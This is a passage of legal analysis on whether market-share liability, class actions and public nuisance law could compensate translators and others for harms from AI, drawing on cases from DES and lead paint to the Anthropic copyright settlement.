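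Market-share liability makes most sense over many cases. Suppose DES injured 100 women, each of whom lost $1 million, and one company sold 30 percent of the pills. That company probably injured about 30 of the women, causing about $30 million of harm. If each woman must prove that the company more likely than not made her pills, it pays nothing, because the chance is only 30 percent each time. Under the same test, a company with 60 percent of sales could have to pay all 100 women in full. Under market-share liability, the first company pays each woman $300,000. The total of $30 million is about right, although each individual payment is wrong because the company caused either all of a woman's injury or none of it.

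Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company might have to pay a woman whom it had very probably never harmed. He also thought it unfair that companies within reach of California's courts would bear the cost of those beyond it. The same court addressed the second objection in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) by limiting each company's liability to its own market share. If the defendants sold 80 percent of the DES, the claimant recovers at most 80 percent of her damages.

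*Brown* restricted the rule in two other ways. A claimant who relied on market shares could not sue for fraud, because fraud depends on what a particular company knew. And a drug maker would be liable for design risks only if it had failed to warn of dangers it knew or could have known about. Mosk feared that a stricter rule would make useful drugs scarce or expensive. He pointed to a childhood vaccine whose price rose from 11 cents a dose in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986 as lawsuits multiplied, with $8 of the new price going into an insurance reserve.

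### Paying for someone else's pill

By 1989 nearly 500 DES cases were pending in New York. California's lawyers had spent years arguing over local markets before settling on a national one, so the New York Court of Appeals adopted a national market from the start in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). Chief Judge Wachtler admitted that this broke the link *Sindell* relied on between a company's payments in a state and the injuries it had caused there. A company with 5 percent of national sales might have sold half the DES in New York or none of it.

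Wachtler therefore based liability on a different ground, the risk that each company had created for the public at large. On that reasoning, a company that sold DES for use in pregnancy must pay even if it proves it did not make the claimant's pill. If a company with 5 percent of sales made an oddly shaped tablet, and the mother is certain that hers were round, the company would owe the daughter nothing in California but 5 percent of her damages in New York. Wachtler thought it would be a windfall for a company to escape liability because its pill happened to be easy to recognise. Judge Mollen, who agreed with him about the national market, pointed out that no other court had refused to let a company clear itself.

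The two versions fit different theories of tort law. On Weinrib's two-person view, *Sindell* is perhaps defensible as a way of coping with lost evidence. *Hymowitz* is much harder to defend, because it lets a judge order payment from a company that provably did not harm the claimant. Calabresi would have less reason to object, since a company that pays in proportion to the risk it creates has an incentive to test its drugs.

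The New York version is more promising for diffuse displacement because it does not require tracing a loss to a particular defendant. But Wachtler called DES "a singular case". He relied partly on the state legislature's decision to reopen expired DES claims, and claimants still had to show that DES had injured them.

The supreme courts of Missouri and Iowa ruled against DES claimants who could not identify the maker. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected market-share liability in 1992 and instead let a daughter claim her full damages from any one of the makers, which could then seek contributions from the others. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords divided damages for an asbestos cancer among employers according to how much each had added to the risk. Parliament reversed that decision within months so that victims could again recover full damages from one employer.

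### Four conditions and the cases that tested them

A claimant who wants a court to divide damages by market share generally has to satisfy four conditions:

- Every defendant did something wrong, such as selling a drug without proper testing or warnings.
- The products are interchangeable, or "fungible", so that a company's share of sales is a fair measure of its share of the harm.
- The claimant has an injury that she can show came from that kind of product.
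- She cannot identify the maker, through no fault of her own.

A lead paint case tested the second and third. Monica Santiago, born in 1972, suffered lead poisoning as a small child in a Boston house whose owners had painted it repeatedly between 1917 and 1970. She sued companies that had made almost all the white lead pigment sold in those years. In *Santiago v. Sherwin Williams Co* (1993), the First Circuit was willing to assume that Massachusetts might accept market-share liability for lead, but it rejected her claim because nobody knew when the harmful layers had been applied. The companies' market shares had changed greatly over the period, and several had been out of the business for much of it, so the court had no particular market whose shares it could use.

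Wisconsin's supreme court took the opposite view in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), by four votes to two according to the Federalist Society. Steven Thomas had lived in two houses built in 1900 and 1905, and lead paint remained legal until 1978, so the paint could have been applied at any time over more than seventy years. The court extended its "risk-contribution" rule from DES to lead pigment. The rule lets a jury divide damages according to how much each company added to the danger, with market share as only one consideration. In the opinion, available at FindLaw, the court drew on the law professor Allen Rostron to explain that products can be interchangeable because they do the same job, look the same, or carry the same risk. The pigment came in three chemical forms, but the court thought it met all three descriptions because lead was the poison in each form.

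The court's rule meant that Thomas did not have to identify the maker of the pigment, and the court accepted that it might hold some innocent companies liable. But Thomas still had to prove that pigment had injured him. Lead also reaches children through water, soil and air, and his learning difficulties could have had other causes. After years of litigation, he lost at trial in 2007 because the jury found that he had swallowed the pigment but that it had not injured him.

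About 170 more lawsuits relied on the *Thomas* decision. Three went to trial in 2019 and produced a $6 million judgment, which an appeals court overturned two years later (Foley & Lardner, *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin's "Risk-Contribution" Theory in Reversing $6 Million Lead Paint*, 2021). Wisconsin's legislature had ended the use of risk-contribution theory in new lead paint cases in 2011, according to Hamilton Consulting. A New York appeals court refused to extend *Hymowitz* to lead pigment, partly because it did not regard lead paint as fungible (Lexplug, *Brenner v. American Cyanamid Co*).

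A lawsuit over handguns raised the question of whether every defendant had done the same wrong. A friend shot and permanently disabled Stephen Fox with a gun that the police never found. Fox and relatives of people killed in other shootings accused manufacturers of carelessly letting guns reach the illegal market. A jury awarded Fox $3.95 million but made only three companies pay, each according to its market share. Hausman gives Beretta's share as 6.03 percent, or about $238,000 of the award. Together, the three companies owed about an eighth of it.

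In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed shooting victims no duty of care in how they marketed and distributed guns, and that market share was the wrong way to divide the damages. As Lexplug's *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp* explains, guns are not interchangeable and the manufacturers had not all behaved alike. One company might supply dealers known to sell to criminals while another checked its dealers carefully. If both sold the same number of guns, a court that looked only at sales would treat them as equally to blame.

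Market-share liability's most important success outside the DES cases involved the petrol additive MTBE. Refiners added it to make petrol burn more cleanly, but it leaked from underground tanks and dissolved easily in groundwater. Petrol from different refiners mixes in pipelines and storage tanks, so a chemist can find MTBE in a well without being able to tell who made it. In 2005 Shira Scheindlin, a federal judge in New York, allowed claims based on the theory that every refiner whose petrol had gone into a leaking tank had contributed to the spill. In 2013 a New Hampshire jury put the cost of the pollution across the state at about $817 million. It found that Exxon Mobil had 28.94 percent of the market, so the company had to pay that share, $236 million. The state's supreme court upheld the award in 2015.

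Nearly $306 million of the total was for testing private wells, because nobody yet knew which of them were polluted. The state recovered money for a loss spread over its residents before it knew which of them had suffered it. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to apply the doctrine to work lost to AI across many people. But the jury had also found Exxon at fault, and MTBE in a well is physical contamination that a laboratory can detect, while no laboratory test can show that a translation contract was cancelled because of AI.

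### Applying the doctrine to AI

Lior argues that market-share liability suits AI well. A few large companies dominate the industry, so a claimant could bring most of the market into court by suing a handful of them. Their models work in similar ways, and some injuries may appear only years later, as with DES. Lior's examples include AI-assisted gene editing and undetected harms from facial recognition. Developers might also keep better records of where their products go, to avoid paying for other companies' mistakes.

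These reasons are persuasive when an AI product that nobody can trace causes physical injury. If a faulty model helped design a gene therapy, and the patients fell ill fifteen years later when the laboratory's records were gone, their position would be much like Sindell's. Lior is less convincing in basing the doctrine morally on the way companies in one industry learn from each other and follow the same safety standards. Mosk in *Sindell* and Wachtler in *Hymowitz* both rejected almost the same argument, because companies in most industries do this and the judges did not want to make each company answer for all the others.

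One difficulty in applying market-share liability to lost work is that models differ. Two translation systems may be fungible in two of Rostron's three senses but not in the other. They may do the same job for a client with a manual to translate, and their finished texts may be indistinguishable. But they may not pose the same risk to translators, because a system good enough for contracts will displace people whom a system fit only for restaurant menus will not. Wisconsin's court avoided a similar problem by looking for the harmful ingredient in every form of the pigment. The common ingredient in translation systems is the ability to translate, which makes them useful rather than defective.

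Developers would also reply that clients, not they, decide whether to stop hiring translators. The pigment makers made a similar argument in *Thomas*, saying that paint companies had decided how much lead to use. The court rejected it because the pigment was already poisonous when it left the factory. By contrast, a translator loses no income to a translation system until a client chooses it over her, which the client is entitled to do.

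Translators would also have difficulty relying on market-share liability because the clients who replaced them keep records. An agency has invoices from the developer whose model it uses, and a court can order it to produce them. If the invoices show that one developer supplied the system that replaced a translator, she can identify that developer and does not need market shares. If the agency's software sent work to two models in the same month, Scheindlin's approach to mixed petrol would fit better than a share of the whole market, because the court would know that both developers were involved. The DES daughters needed a special rule because decades had passed. A translator who sues within a year or two would often have better evidence than they did, and the better record-keeping Lior hopes for would give her even less reason to rely on market shares.

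Even if a court accepted the doctrine, it would have to decide how to measure market share. Suppose two developers each translate a million pages, and one charges 10 cents a page while the other charges 1 cent. The first has 91 percent of the market by revenue but only half by pages. The cheaper service may well have displaced more people. DES raised a smaller version of this problem because its pills came in different doses, but nobody supposed that a more expensive pill was more dangerous.

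Some developers let anyone download and run their models for free. They have no sales to count, and downloads are a poor substitute because an agency might download a model once and use it for a million pages. In 1984, Washington's supreme court dealt with missing sales records by presuming that all the defendants had equal shares until they proved otherwise. Four developers would start with 25 percent each, and if one proved that it had 10 percent, the other three would rise to 30 percent. That may be fair when old records have disappeared, but here it would reward the largest developer for keeping quiet about its real share. Under *Brown*'s rule, translators would lose the part of their damages that corresponded to a free model whose developer they could not sue.

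### Dividing the translators' loss

The translators example avoids most of these difficulties by assuming that nobody disputes the $1 billion loss or the four developers' market shares. The amount each developer would owe still depends on how much of that loss results from wrongful conduct.

| Developer's market share | If the whole loss results from wrongful conduct | If a tenth of it does | If the conduct was lawful |
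|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | $400 million | $40 million | $0 |
| 30 percent | $300 million | $30 million | $0 |
| 20 percent | $200 million | $20 million | $0 |
| 10 percent | $100 million | $10 million | $0 |
| All four | $1 billion | $100 million | $0 |

The $400 million figure would be right only if translators would have kept the whole $1 billion had the developers acted lawfully. That might be so if offering AI translation were itself a wrong, but the competition cases strongly suggest that it is not.

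In the middle case, the wrong causes only part of the loss. Suppose all four developers carelessly published inflated accuracy figures. Clients who knew the true figures would have left a tenth of the lost work with human translators and given the rest to AI anyway. Measured against a world with honest figures and plenty of AI translation, the loss from the wrong is $100 million. The largest developer's share is $40 million, or $400 for the average translator.

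Market-share liability works here only if all the developers were careless. If the largest developer alone had published false figures, it would have caused the whole $100 million loss. Dividing that loss by market share would make it pay only $40 million and make the other three developers pay $60 million for something they did not do. *Hamilton* is a warning against this mistake. If translators accused the developers of lying rather than carelessness, the translators could not rely on market shares at all under *Brown*.

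A translator would also have to show that she was among those who lost work because of the false figures. Market-share liability divides a loss among developers, but it does not show which translators lost clients to AI and which lost them to the slump in publishing. Some courts have considered awarding each member of a group damages in proportion to the chance that the defendant harmed her, which would be a further departure from the ordinary rules. Even a translator who could prove her loss exactly would face the rule in *Robins* against claims for purely economic loss.

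Market-share liability determines who pays for a legal injury that the claimant has already proved. It cannot establish that injury, so developers who acted lawfully would owe nothing under it. Sindell needed the doctrine because she had a tumour and did not know whom to sue. The translators can already identify the developers, but they have not yet shown a court that anyone wronged them.

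## Class actions: whether a group can have a claim that no member has

AI costs the average translator in the example $10,000 a year, and a translator who sued alone might spend millions on economists and software experts to prove it. A class action makes the claim affordable by letting one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. If the experts cost $5 million, each of the 100,000 translators bears $50. The representatives do not need the others' permission, but a judge must first approve, or "certify", the class. In a class action for damages, members can opt out, and the result binds everyone who stays in.

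Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a class action only if the members are too numerous to join one lawsuit individually and share at least one question of law or fact. The representatives' claims must be typical of the class, and their interests must not seriously conflict with those of other members. In a class action for damages, the shared questions must also outweigh those that differ from person to person.

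On the orthodox view, a class action only joins claims that its members already have. In 1934 Congress let the Supreme Court write rules of procedure on condition that they did not "abridge, enlarge or modify any substantive right". In *Shady Grove v. Allstate* (2010), an insurer allegedly owed a clinic about $500 in interest on a late payment, and the clinic sued on behalf of a class whose claims came to more than $5 million. Justice Scalia, writing for himself and three colleagues, described a class action as a form of joinder that leaves everyone's legal rights unchanged. The insurer's potential liability was about ten thousand times larger only because so many others said it owed them interest too. By the same reasoning, translators have no claim as a group if none of them has one individually.

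### The limits on certification

In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), lawyers negotiated a settlement between 20 asbestos companies and people exposed to asbestos who had not yet sued, a class that might have run to millions. They filed it on the same day as the complaint. The Supreme Court held that these people had too little in common to form a single class. They had been exposed to different products for different lengths of time, some had cancer while others felt well, and the law varied from state to state. Their interests also conflicted, because sick members wanted generous payments at once and healthy ones wanted a fund that would still have money in twenty years. Translators might be divided too. Those who have lost their clients want damages, while those who now earn a living by correcting AI drafts may prefer the developers to stay in business.

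In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women sued for alleged discrimination in pay and promotion on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former employees. Women held 70 percent of the hourly jobs in Wal-Mart's stores but only 33 percent of the management posts. The company left most pay and promotion decisions to local managers. Justice Scalia, writing for a five-justice majority, held that the women had not identified a question that a court could answer for all of them together. He reasoned that a company-wide gap did not show why a particular manager had passed over a particular woman.

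All nine justices also rejected a lower court's plan for calculating back pay. A court official would have examined a sample of the women's claims, and the judge would have applied the sample's success rate and average award to everyone else. Scalia called this "Trial by Formula" and held that Wal-Mart was entitled to contest each woman's claim. Many lawyers thought the ruling had ended inventive uses of statistics in class actions, according to Salib's *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* (2022).

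In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), more than two million cable subscribers around Philadelphia accused Comcast of raising prices through four anticompetitive practices. The trial judge let them proceed as a class only on the theory that Comcast had deterred rivals from building competing networks. Their expert put the overcharge at about $876 million, but the counterfactual baseline in his model was a world without any of the four practices. Five justices rejected the class because a damages model must measure only the loss that follows from the theory the judge has accepted. Translators would fail for the same reason if they sued only over the developers' inflated accuracy figures, which caused $100 million of their loss, but presented a model of the whole $1 billion.

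Three years later, in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Court let a class rely on an average. Workers at a Tyson pork plant in Iowa wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded that time, so an expert made 744 video observations and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day in some departments and 21.25 in another. A jury awarded the class of 3,344 workers about $2.9 million. The Court upheld the award, and Justice Kennedy reasoned that a class may rely on a sample if each member could have relied on it when suing alone. Each worker could have done so here, because she did much the same thing each day as the colleagues on film and the law had required Tyson to keep records.

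That condition excludes most translators. A translator of poetry may have lost nothing, so the profession's average loss would prove very little in that translator's lawsuit. No law requires a developer to record whose work its model replaced, either.

### Uniform systems and personalised ones

Certification is easier when a defendant has treated everyone alike. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, argued in 2026 that AI will often make treatment more uniform. If Wal-Mart had used one algorithm for its decisions instead of leaving them to managers at thousands of stores, the women could have tested the algorithm for bias, and the result would have been relevant to every woman's claim. Tenants have brought a case of this kind over RealPage, whose software suggests rents to landlords across the United States. They say that landlords who once set rents separately now collude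 through the software. The defendants answer that the software only makes recommendations, which each landlord may accept or reject.

Job applicants have also based a group claim on a shared system. In May 2025 a federal judge in California conditionally allowed a collective action, a type of group lawsuit that people must choose to join, against the software company Workday. The plaintiff says that Workday's AI hiring tools discriminate by age, race and disability. According to Secretariat's *The Class Action Implications of AI-Driven Decisions* (2026), the central issue in such cases is whether reliance on AI amounts to a common policy.

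AI can also make treatment less uniform. A broker that used to send every customer the same brochure may now use a chatbot that has a different conversation with each one. If customers allege deception, a judge may have to examine each conversation. Developers also deliberately add some randomness to language models' answers, so two customers with the same savings and question may receive different advice.

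Wilf-Townsend thinks legislators can influence which effect prevails. They can make the developer of a system liable as well as the companies that use it, because the developer's decisions are more likely to be common to everyone affected. They can also prohibit a practice regardless of its results. In a Massachusetts case, a job applicant at the pharmacy chain CVS says that an AI assessment of his honesty in a video interview was an illegal lie detector test. If he is right, everyone who took the test has the same claim, whether or not they got the job.

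When AI displaces translators, the developer releases one model to everybody, but the translators lose work through thousands of separate decisions by clients. A class of translators would therefore do better to challenge something the developer did once, such as publishing a false accuracy figure. The class would still need to explain how that figure affected clients who had other reasons to switch to the model.

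### When nobody can tell who was harmed

Statistics can sometimes show that a defendant has harmed some members of a group even though nobody can tell which ones. Wilf-Townsend calls this a probabilistic wrong. He imagines a brokerage that must act in its customers' best interests but whose chatbot steers them towards products that earn the firm more. An unbiased chatbot would have recommended those products to 4,000 customers, but this one recommended them to 5,000, so it steered about 1,000 people wrongly. Running the conversations again would not identify them, because the chatbot might give the same customer different advice each time.

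Suppose each of the 1,000 lost $1,000. The outcome depends on which rule a court applies.

| Rule | Each of the 1,000 who were steered | Each of the other 4,000 | The firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each customer must prove their own loss | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The court presumes that every customer was steered | $1,000 | $1,000 | $5 million |
| The court divides the group's loss equally | $200 | $200 | $1 million |
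| The court somehow knows who was steered | $1,000 | $0 | $1 million |

Under the ordinary standard of proof, every customer loses because each had only a one-in-five chance of having been steered. If the firm had steered 3,999 people and left the same 4,000 alone, each customer's chance would still have been below one half, and all of them would lose. Wilf-Townsend favours considering the third rule, under which all 5,000 recover a fifth of what a steered customer lost. The firm then pays for the harm it did, although no individual receives the right amount.

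Another of his examples involves a video platform whose moderation system rejects Black creators' videos about 20 percent more often than similar videos by others. Even with perfect records, there may be no correct answer to whether an unbiased system would have accepted a particular video, because two unbiased systems can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about it.

In a 1984 article on mass exposure to toxic products, David Rosenberg of Harvard Law School proposed a form of proportionate recovery. Companies would pay in proportion to the probability that they had caused each illness, and courts would handle the claims as class actions. If a chemical raises the number of cancers in a town from 100 to 125, nobody can say which 25 it caused. Each patient has a 20 percent chance of being one of them, so each would recover 20 percent of their damages. Without such a rule, Rosenberg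 argued, a company could expose people to a considerable risk and pay nothing, as long as it did not double the number of cancers.

Judge Jack Weinstein discussed this reasoning at length in the same year, when he considered a $180 million settlement between seven chemical companies and Vietnam veterans exposed to the herbicide Agent Orange. The settlement eventually paid disabled veterans and the families of veterans who had died, without requiring proof that the herbicide was responsible. In 1985 Weinstein dismissed the claims of veterans who had opted out, because they had no adequate evidence that the herbicide had caused their illnesses. The group had obtained money for losses that its members could not prove separately. But the companies had agreed to pay, partly to end the litigation, and Weinstein thought the evidence of causation was weak. American judges have rarely imposed proportionate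 damages on a defendant who had not agreed to them.

*Random Sampling of and in Adjudications* (2025) proposes a way around the Supreme Court's hostility to statistical proof. Victims would transfer their claims to a trust or partnership, which could then use random sampling in a single lawsuit. In the brokerage example, a trust that held all 5,000 claims would own the 1,000 good ones, whichever they were. A defendant would probably reply that the trust cannot prove more than the people who transferred their claims to it could have proved. The arrangement is also voluntary, so somebody would have to persuade 5,000 customers to sign up, and most of them would expect to receive $200.

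### Due process and the people who lost nothing

A defendant's main objection is that the Constitution's guarantee of due process lets it contest each claim. The brokerage might have a recording in which a customer asked for the high-profit product by name. If she sued alone, the recording would probably defeat her claim, but under an equal division she would collect $200 like everyone else. Defenders of proportionate recovery can answer that such evidence should reduce the estimate of how many people the chatbot steered. If the total is correct, the way the court divides it does not increase what the firm pays. This answer is persuasive only if the firm can fully challenge the total, including the expert's account of how an honest chatbot would have behaved.

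Members with strong evidence have a complaint too. A customer whose transcript clearly shows the chatbot steering her would give up $800 so that others could receive something. She can opt out, but if everyone with strong evidence does, the remaining claims are worth less than a fifth each.

Paying people who lost nothing is harder to defend in federal court. Four-fifths of the brokerage's $1 million would go to customers who would have bought the same product anyway, and under *TransUnion* every class member needs a concrete injury to recover damages. In *Labcorp v. Davis*, the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether a court may certify a class that includes uninjured people, but it dismissed the case in 2025 without deciding. Weinrib's two-person view of tort law is another argument against such payments.

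Wilf-Townsend suggests that a legislature could reduce the difficulty by fixing a sum for every customer who dealt with the self-dealing chatbot, on the ground that all of them expected honest advice and none received it. Each would then have a real complaint, and nobody would need to determine who had bought the wrong product. But it is doubtful that a federal court would regard bad advice that changed nothing as a concrete injury.

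### When no single contribution matters

In the brokerage example, 1,000 people have good claims, even if nobody can identify them. A group claim is more radical when no member has a good claim. In *Aggregation and Law* (2012), Ariel Porat and Eric Posner examined courts' general reluctance to add things together. They began with a person who has two independent claims, each with a 40 percent chance of being valid. The chance that at least one is valid is 64 percent, but a court that considers them separately will reject both. They distinguished this from a case in which the facts are clear and neither complaint is serious enough for a remedy on its own, though the two together would be.

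Courts sometimes add up minor complaints. An employee who sues over harassment can rely on months of remarks, none of which would support a claim by itself. But those remarks were all directed at her, whereas the complaints in a class action belong to different people, and no member has suffered the total.

Wilf-Townsend uses the term "aggregate wrong" for conduct that becomes a wrong only in combination. His example is a group of authors who have each written one book that few people read. A developer copies all the books to train a language model, and a court decides that the copying was unlawful. The authors claim the profit that the developer made from their work, under the law of unjust enrichment, rather than lost sales. The developer's experts show that the model would have been just as good if any one book had been left out, while the authors' experts show that it would have been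 too poor to sell if all of them had been.

Suppose a developer makes a $100 million profit from a model trained on 50,000 books, each by a different author. Removing any single book would leave the profit unchanged, but removing all of them would reduce it to zero. If the authors sue one at a time, the developer keeps the whole profit, but if a court treats them as one claimant and divides the profit equally, each receives $2,000.

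Courts have long dealt with the reverse situation, in which several defendants together injure one person and each can argue that its own part made no difference. Judges often refuse to let all of them escape liability. But Wilf-Townsend concedes that no general doctrine lets a class hold a claim that its members lack. He thinks judges might allow such a claim in unjust enrichment, which developed from a flexible body of law, but that other claims would probably need legislation. Legislators could also authorise private people to sue for the public without a class, as whistleblowers already do when a contractor defrauds the federal government.

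This proposal answers part of Sag's objection that individual rights are poorly suited to collective harms, because the group could claim what no single author could. But it still depends on individual rights, since Wilf-Townsend assumes that the developer acted unlawfully towards every author when it copied her book. Only the profit is collective, and nobody would need to trace it if the law fixed a payment for each copied book.

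### The Anthropic settlement

American copyright law already sets payments of that kind, and they helped authors and publishers obtain $1.5 billion from Anthropic. One of their lawyers called it the largest known copyright recovery in history, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement concerns Anthropic's downloading of books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, not the training that Judge Alsup had found to be fair use.

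Alsup certified the class before the parties settled. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, his ruling on preliminary approval, he found that the settlement covered substantially the same people. The lawyers in *Amchem*, by contrast, designed their class and their settlement together. Alsup also added a sentence to the definition limiting the class to owners of books on an agreed list. Each listed book has a standard identifying number and a timely copyright registration, so the court could establish who owned it, and the owner could seek statutory damages of $750 to $150,000. For all 482,460 listed works, total statutory damages would range from about $362 million to $72 billion.

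Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the final terms on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). By April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3 percent, and only 350 valid opt-outs had arrived on time. She rejected objections that about $3,000 a work was too little. The class might have lost at trial, and even a verdict of many billions might not have survived, because courts have questioned whether enormous statutory damages for a large class violate the defendant's right to due process.

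She also cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to about $101.6 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that this left about $3,127 for each claimed work. Two groups of lawyers appealed over their exclusion from the fees, and a class member appealed over the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. About 100 authors and publishers who had opted out sued separately. Despite the appeals, the administrator expected to send about 70 percent of each award in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website. The rest will follow Anthropic's final payment into the fund.

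The list that made the class manageable also left out many people whose books Anthropic had copied. An author whose publisher never registered her book receives nothing from the settlement, although she keeps whatever claim she had. According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), the most substantial objections came from people outside the class, whom the court declined to hear.

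The settlement also pays those who hold rights in the copied books, whether or not they lost income. Authors and publishers divide most payments equally if the publishing contract is still in force. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, and Writer Beware estimates the publisher's half of the payments at about $21 million. NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) reports that some writers consider the sum small beside the continuing threat they see from AI companies. They have not given up their claims over that threat, because the settlement releases Anthropic from claims about its past copying of the listed books but not from claims about what its models produce or about its conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards.

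### The translators as a class

The $100 million loss from the developers' inflated accuracy figures is one-fifteenth of the $1.5 billion fall in the profession's earnings. Under Rosenberg's approach, a translator whose income fell by $30,000 could recover $2,000. She could prove the fall with her tax returns and would not have to show that any of her clients had read the figures.

A federal judge would probably object that many members of this class had lost work only to honest AI competition or to the slump in publishing. Statistics would support the $100 million total without identifying who had lost the money, and the judge could not rely on *Tyson* unless each translator could use the same statistics in an individual suit. A state court might be more flexible about the proof, but the translators would still face the rule against claims for purely economic loss.

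The 20,000 translators whose published work the developers copied are in a similar position to the minor authors. If a court found the copying unlawful, and the models depended on the translations as a whole but not on any single one, the translators could argue for a share of the profits.

The other 80,000 would benefit only if the law treated displacement itself as a wrong once it reached a certain scale. No existing rule sets the number of lawful sales that together become unlawful, and the 1934 statute prevents a judge from creating such a rule by certifying a class.

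Even if a legislature created such a claim, people who never entered the profession would be hard to notify. The administrators of the Anthropic settlement could send notices to 594,945 potential class members only because publishers and registries had records of who owned the books.

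## Public nuisance: harm to a right held in common

A public nuisance claim concerns a right that people hold in common, unlike a class action, which combines claims that belong to separate people. In medieval England the Crown used public nuisance to clear roads and waterways. Everyone had a right to pass, so a ditch across the highway wronged everyone. If a state could show that AI had damaged such a common right, it would not need to find out which translators had lost clients, or whom the bank in the first section would have hired.

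American officials have since used public nuisance against sewage, brothels and, in the 1890s, a railway strike. According to Kendrick's *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance*, plaintiffs also relied on it in the lawsuits that drove tobacco companies to settle for $246 billion, and in more than 3,000 lawsuits over opioid painkillers.

### From a crime to a tort

The usual American definition comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 821B, published in 1979, defines a public nuisance as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public". An interference may be unreasonable on any of three grounds:

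- It significantly affects public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience.
- A statute or regulation prohibits the conduct.
- The conduct is continuing or has lasting effects, and the defendant knows or has reason to know that it significantly affects the public right.

The first draft, by the tort scholar William Prosser, required the interference to be "criminal". *The New Public Nuisance* (Merrill, 2023) recounts that Prosser did extensive research to show that the law had always required a crime. The Institute's members rejected his definition, he resigned, and his successor changed the word to "unreasonable". Under Prosser's wording, a state could not have complained about a lawful translation service.

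The right must also be common, and a right is not common merely because many people suffer. The Institute's commentary gives the example of a polluted stream. Pollution that stops fifty or a hundred landowners from using the water on their own land is not a public nuisance for that reason alone. It becomes one if it closes a public beach, or kills the fish in a navigable river so that nobody can fish there.

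The Institute published a narrower rule in 2020, in the *Restatement (Third)* volume on economic harm. Section 8 lets a claimant recover financial losses from someone whose wrongful conduct harms or obstructs a public resource or public space, if those losses differ in kind from the rest of the community's. The commentary excludes claims over dangerous products such as tobacco, guns and lead paint, and leaves them to product liability law. The section concerns claims for financial losses, so it does not settle what conduct a state official may ask a court to stop.

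### Who may sue

A private person who wants damages for a public nuisance must show a "special injury", meaning harm beyond what the public suffers. Otherwise every traveller could sue over one blocked road. In an English case of 1535, Justice Fitzherbert gave the example of a man who rides at night into a ditch that someone has dug across the highway, and would have let him sue because he had suffered more than anyone else. Most modern American courts are stricter and require harm of a different kind from the public's.

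In 2001, New York's highest court rejected both the negligence and the public nuisance claims of businesses near the collapsed tower on Madison Avenue. The nuisance claims failed because every other business in the area had suffered in the same way. The rule therefore becomes harder to satisfy as a loss spreads. A translator might argue that she has lost income while the public has lost something vaguer, such as a working labour market. But a judge could answer that everyone who works for a living has suffered much the same loss.

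Governments avoid the special-injury rule when they ask for abatement, because they represent the public whose right is at stake. They also don't need to assemble a class of claimants or prove what each resident lost. Damages are harder for a state to recover. In 2004 a federal judge held that New Mexico could recover damages for polluted groundwater only if it had suffered a separate loss of its own. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) discusses that ruling and quotes a state statute that lets any private citizen sue in the state's name to abate a public nuisance. A translator in Santa Fe could sue under this statute without a special injury, but she could not recover her lost fees.

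### Lead paint in private homes

Rhode Island and local governments in California sued makers of lead pigment over paint that was poisoning children in old houses. Rhode Island won a jury verdict against three companies in 2006, and its clean-up plan would have cost about $2.4 billion. In *State v. Lead Industries Association* (2008), the state's supreme court threw the case out, so the three companies paid nothing under the verdict.

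The court gave two main reasons. First, it held that a public right concerns something indivisible that everyone shares, such as air, water or a highway. Each child has a right not to be poisoned, but those rights remain separate however many children there are. Second, the companies had lost control of the pigment long before it hurt anyone. By then it was on the walls of houses that other people owned, and the court thought that only someone in control of a nuisance could abate it.

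In California, ten cities and counties persuaded a trial judge to order three companies to pay $1.15 billion over lead paint in homes. The state's Court of Appeal largely agreed in *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017). It described housing as an essential community resource, comparable to water and electricity, and held that lead paint interfered with the public's right to housing that does not poison children. The companies were liable whether or not they controlled the paint, because they had helped to create the danger by promoting it for use inside homes when they knew it was harmful. The Court of Appeal found too little evidence connecting that promotion to houses built after 1950, so the trial judge reduced the sum to $409 million. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

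The Rhode Island court's reasoning was closer to the stream example, since lead in a bedroom harms the family living there without taking anything from the neighbours. California's reasoning is more useful to translators. If housing is a community resource because everyone needs somewhere to live, a state could argue the same about paid work. But liability in *ConAgra* depended on the defendants knowingly promoting a poison, and the court did not hold that selling paint was itself a nuisance.

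### Opioids and lawful products

The opioid lawsuits are a better guide to AI than the paint cases because opioid painkillers are lawful and useful. After settling with Purdue Pharma for $270 million and Teva for $85 million, Oklahoma became the first state to take an opioid maker to trial, and in 2019 a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million. According to Kendrick, Oklahoma appealed because it wanted about twenty times as much.

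Oklahoma's supreme court reversed that judgment in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), leaving the state with nothing from it. The court held that making and selling a product rarely violates a public right. Johnson & Johnson had no control over its pills once it had sold them, and the court feared that manufacturers would otherwise remain liable forever. It said nuisance law was for "discrete, localized problems, not policy problems". The replacement of workers across an economy is plainly a policy problem in this sense.

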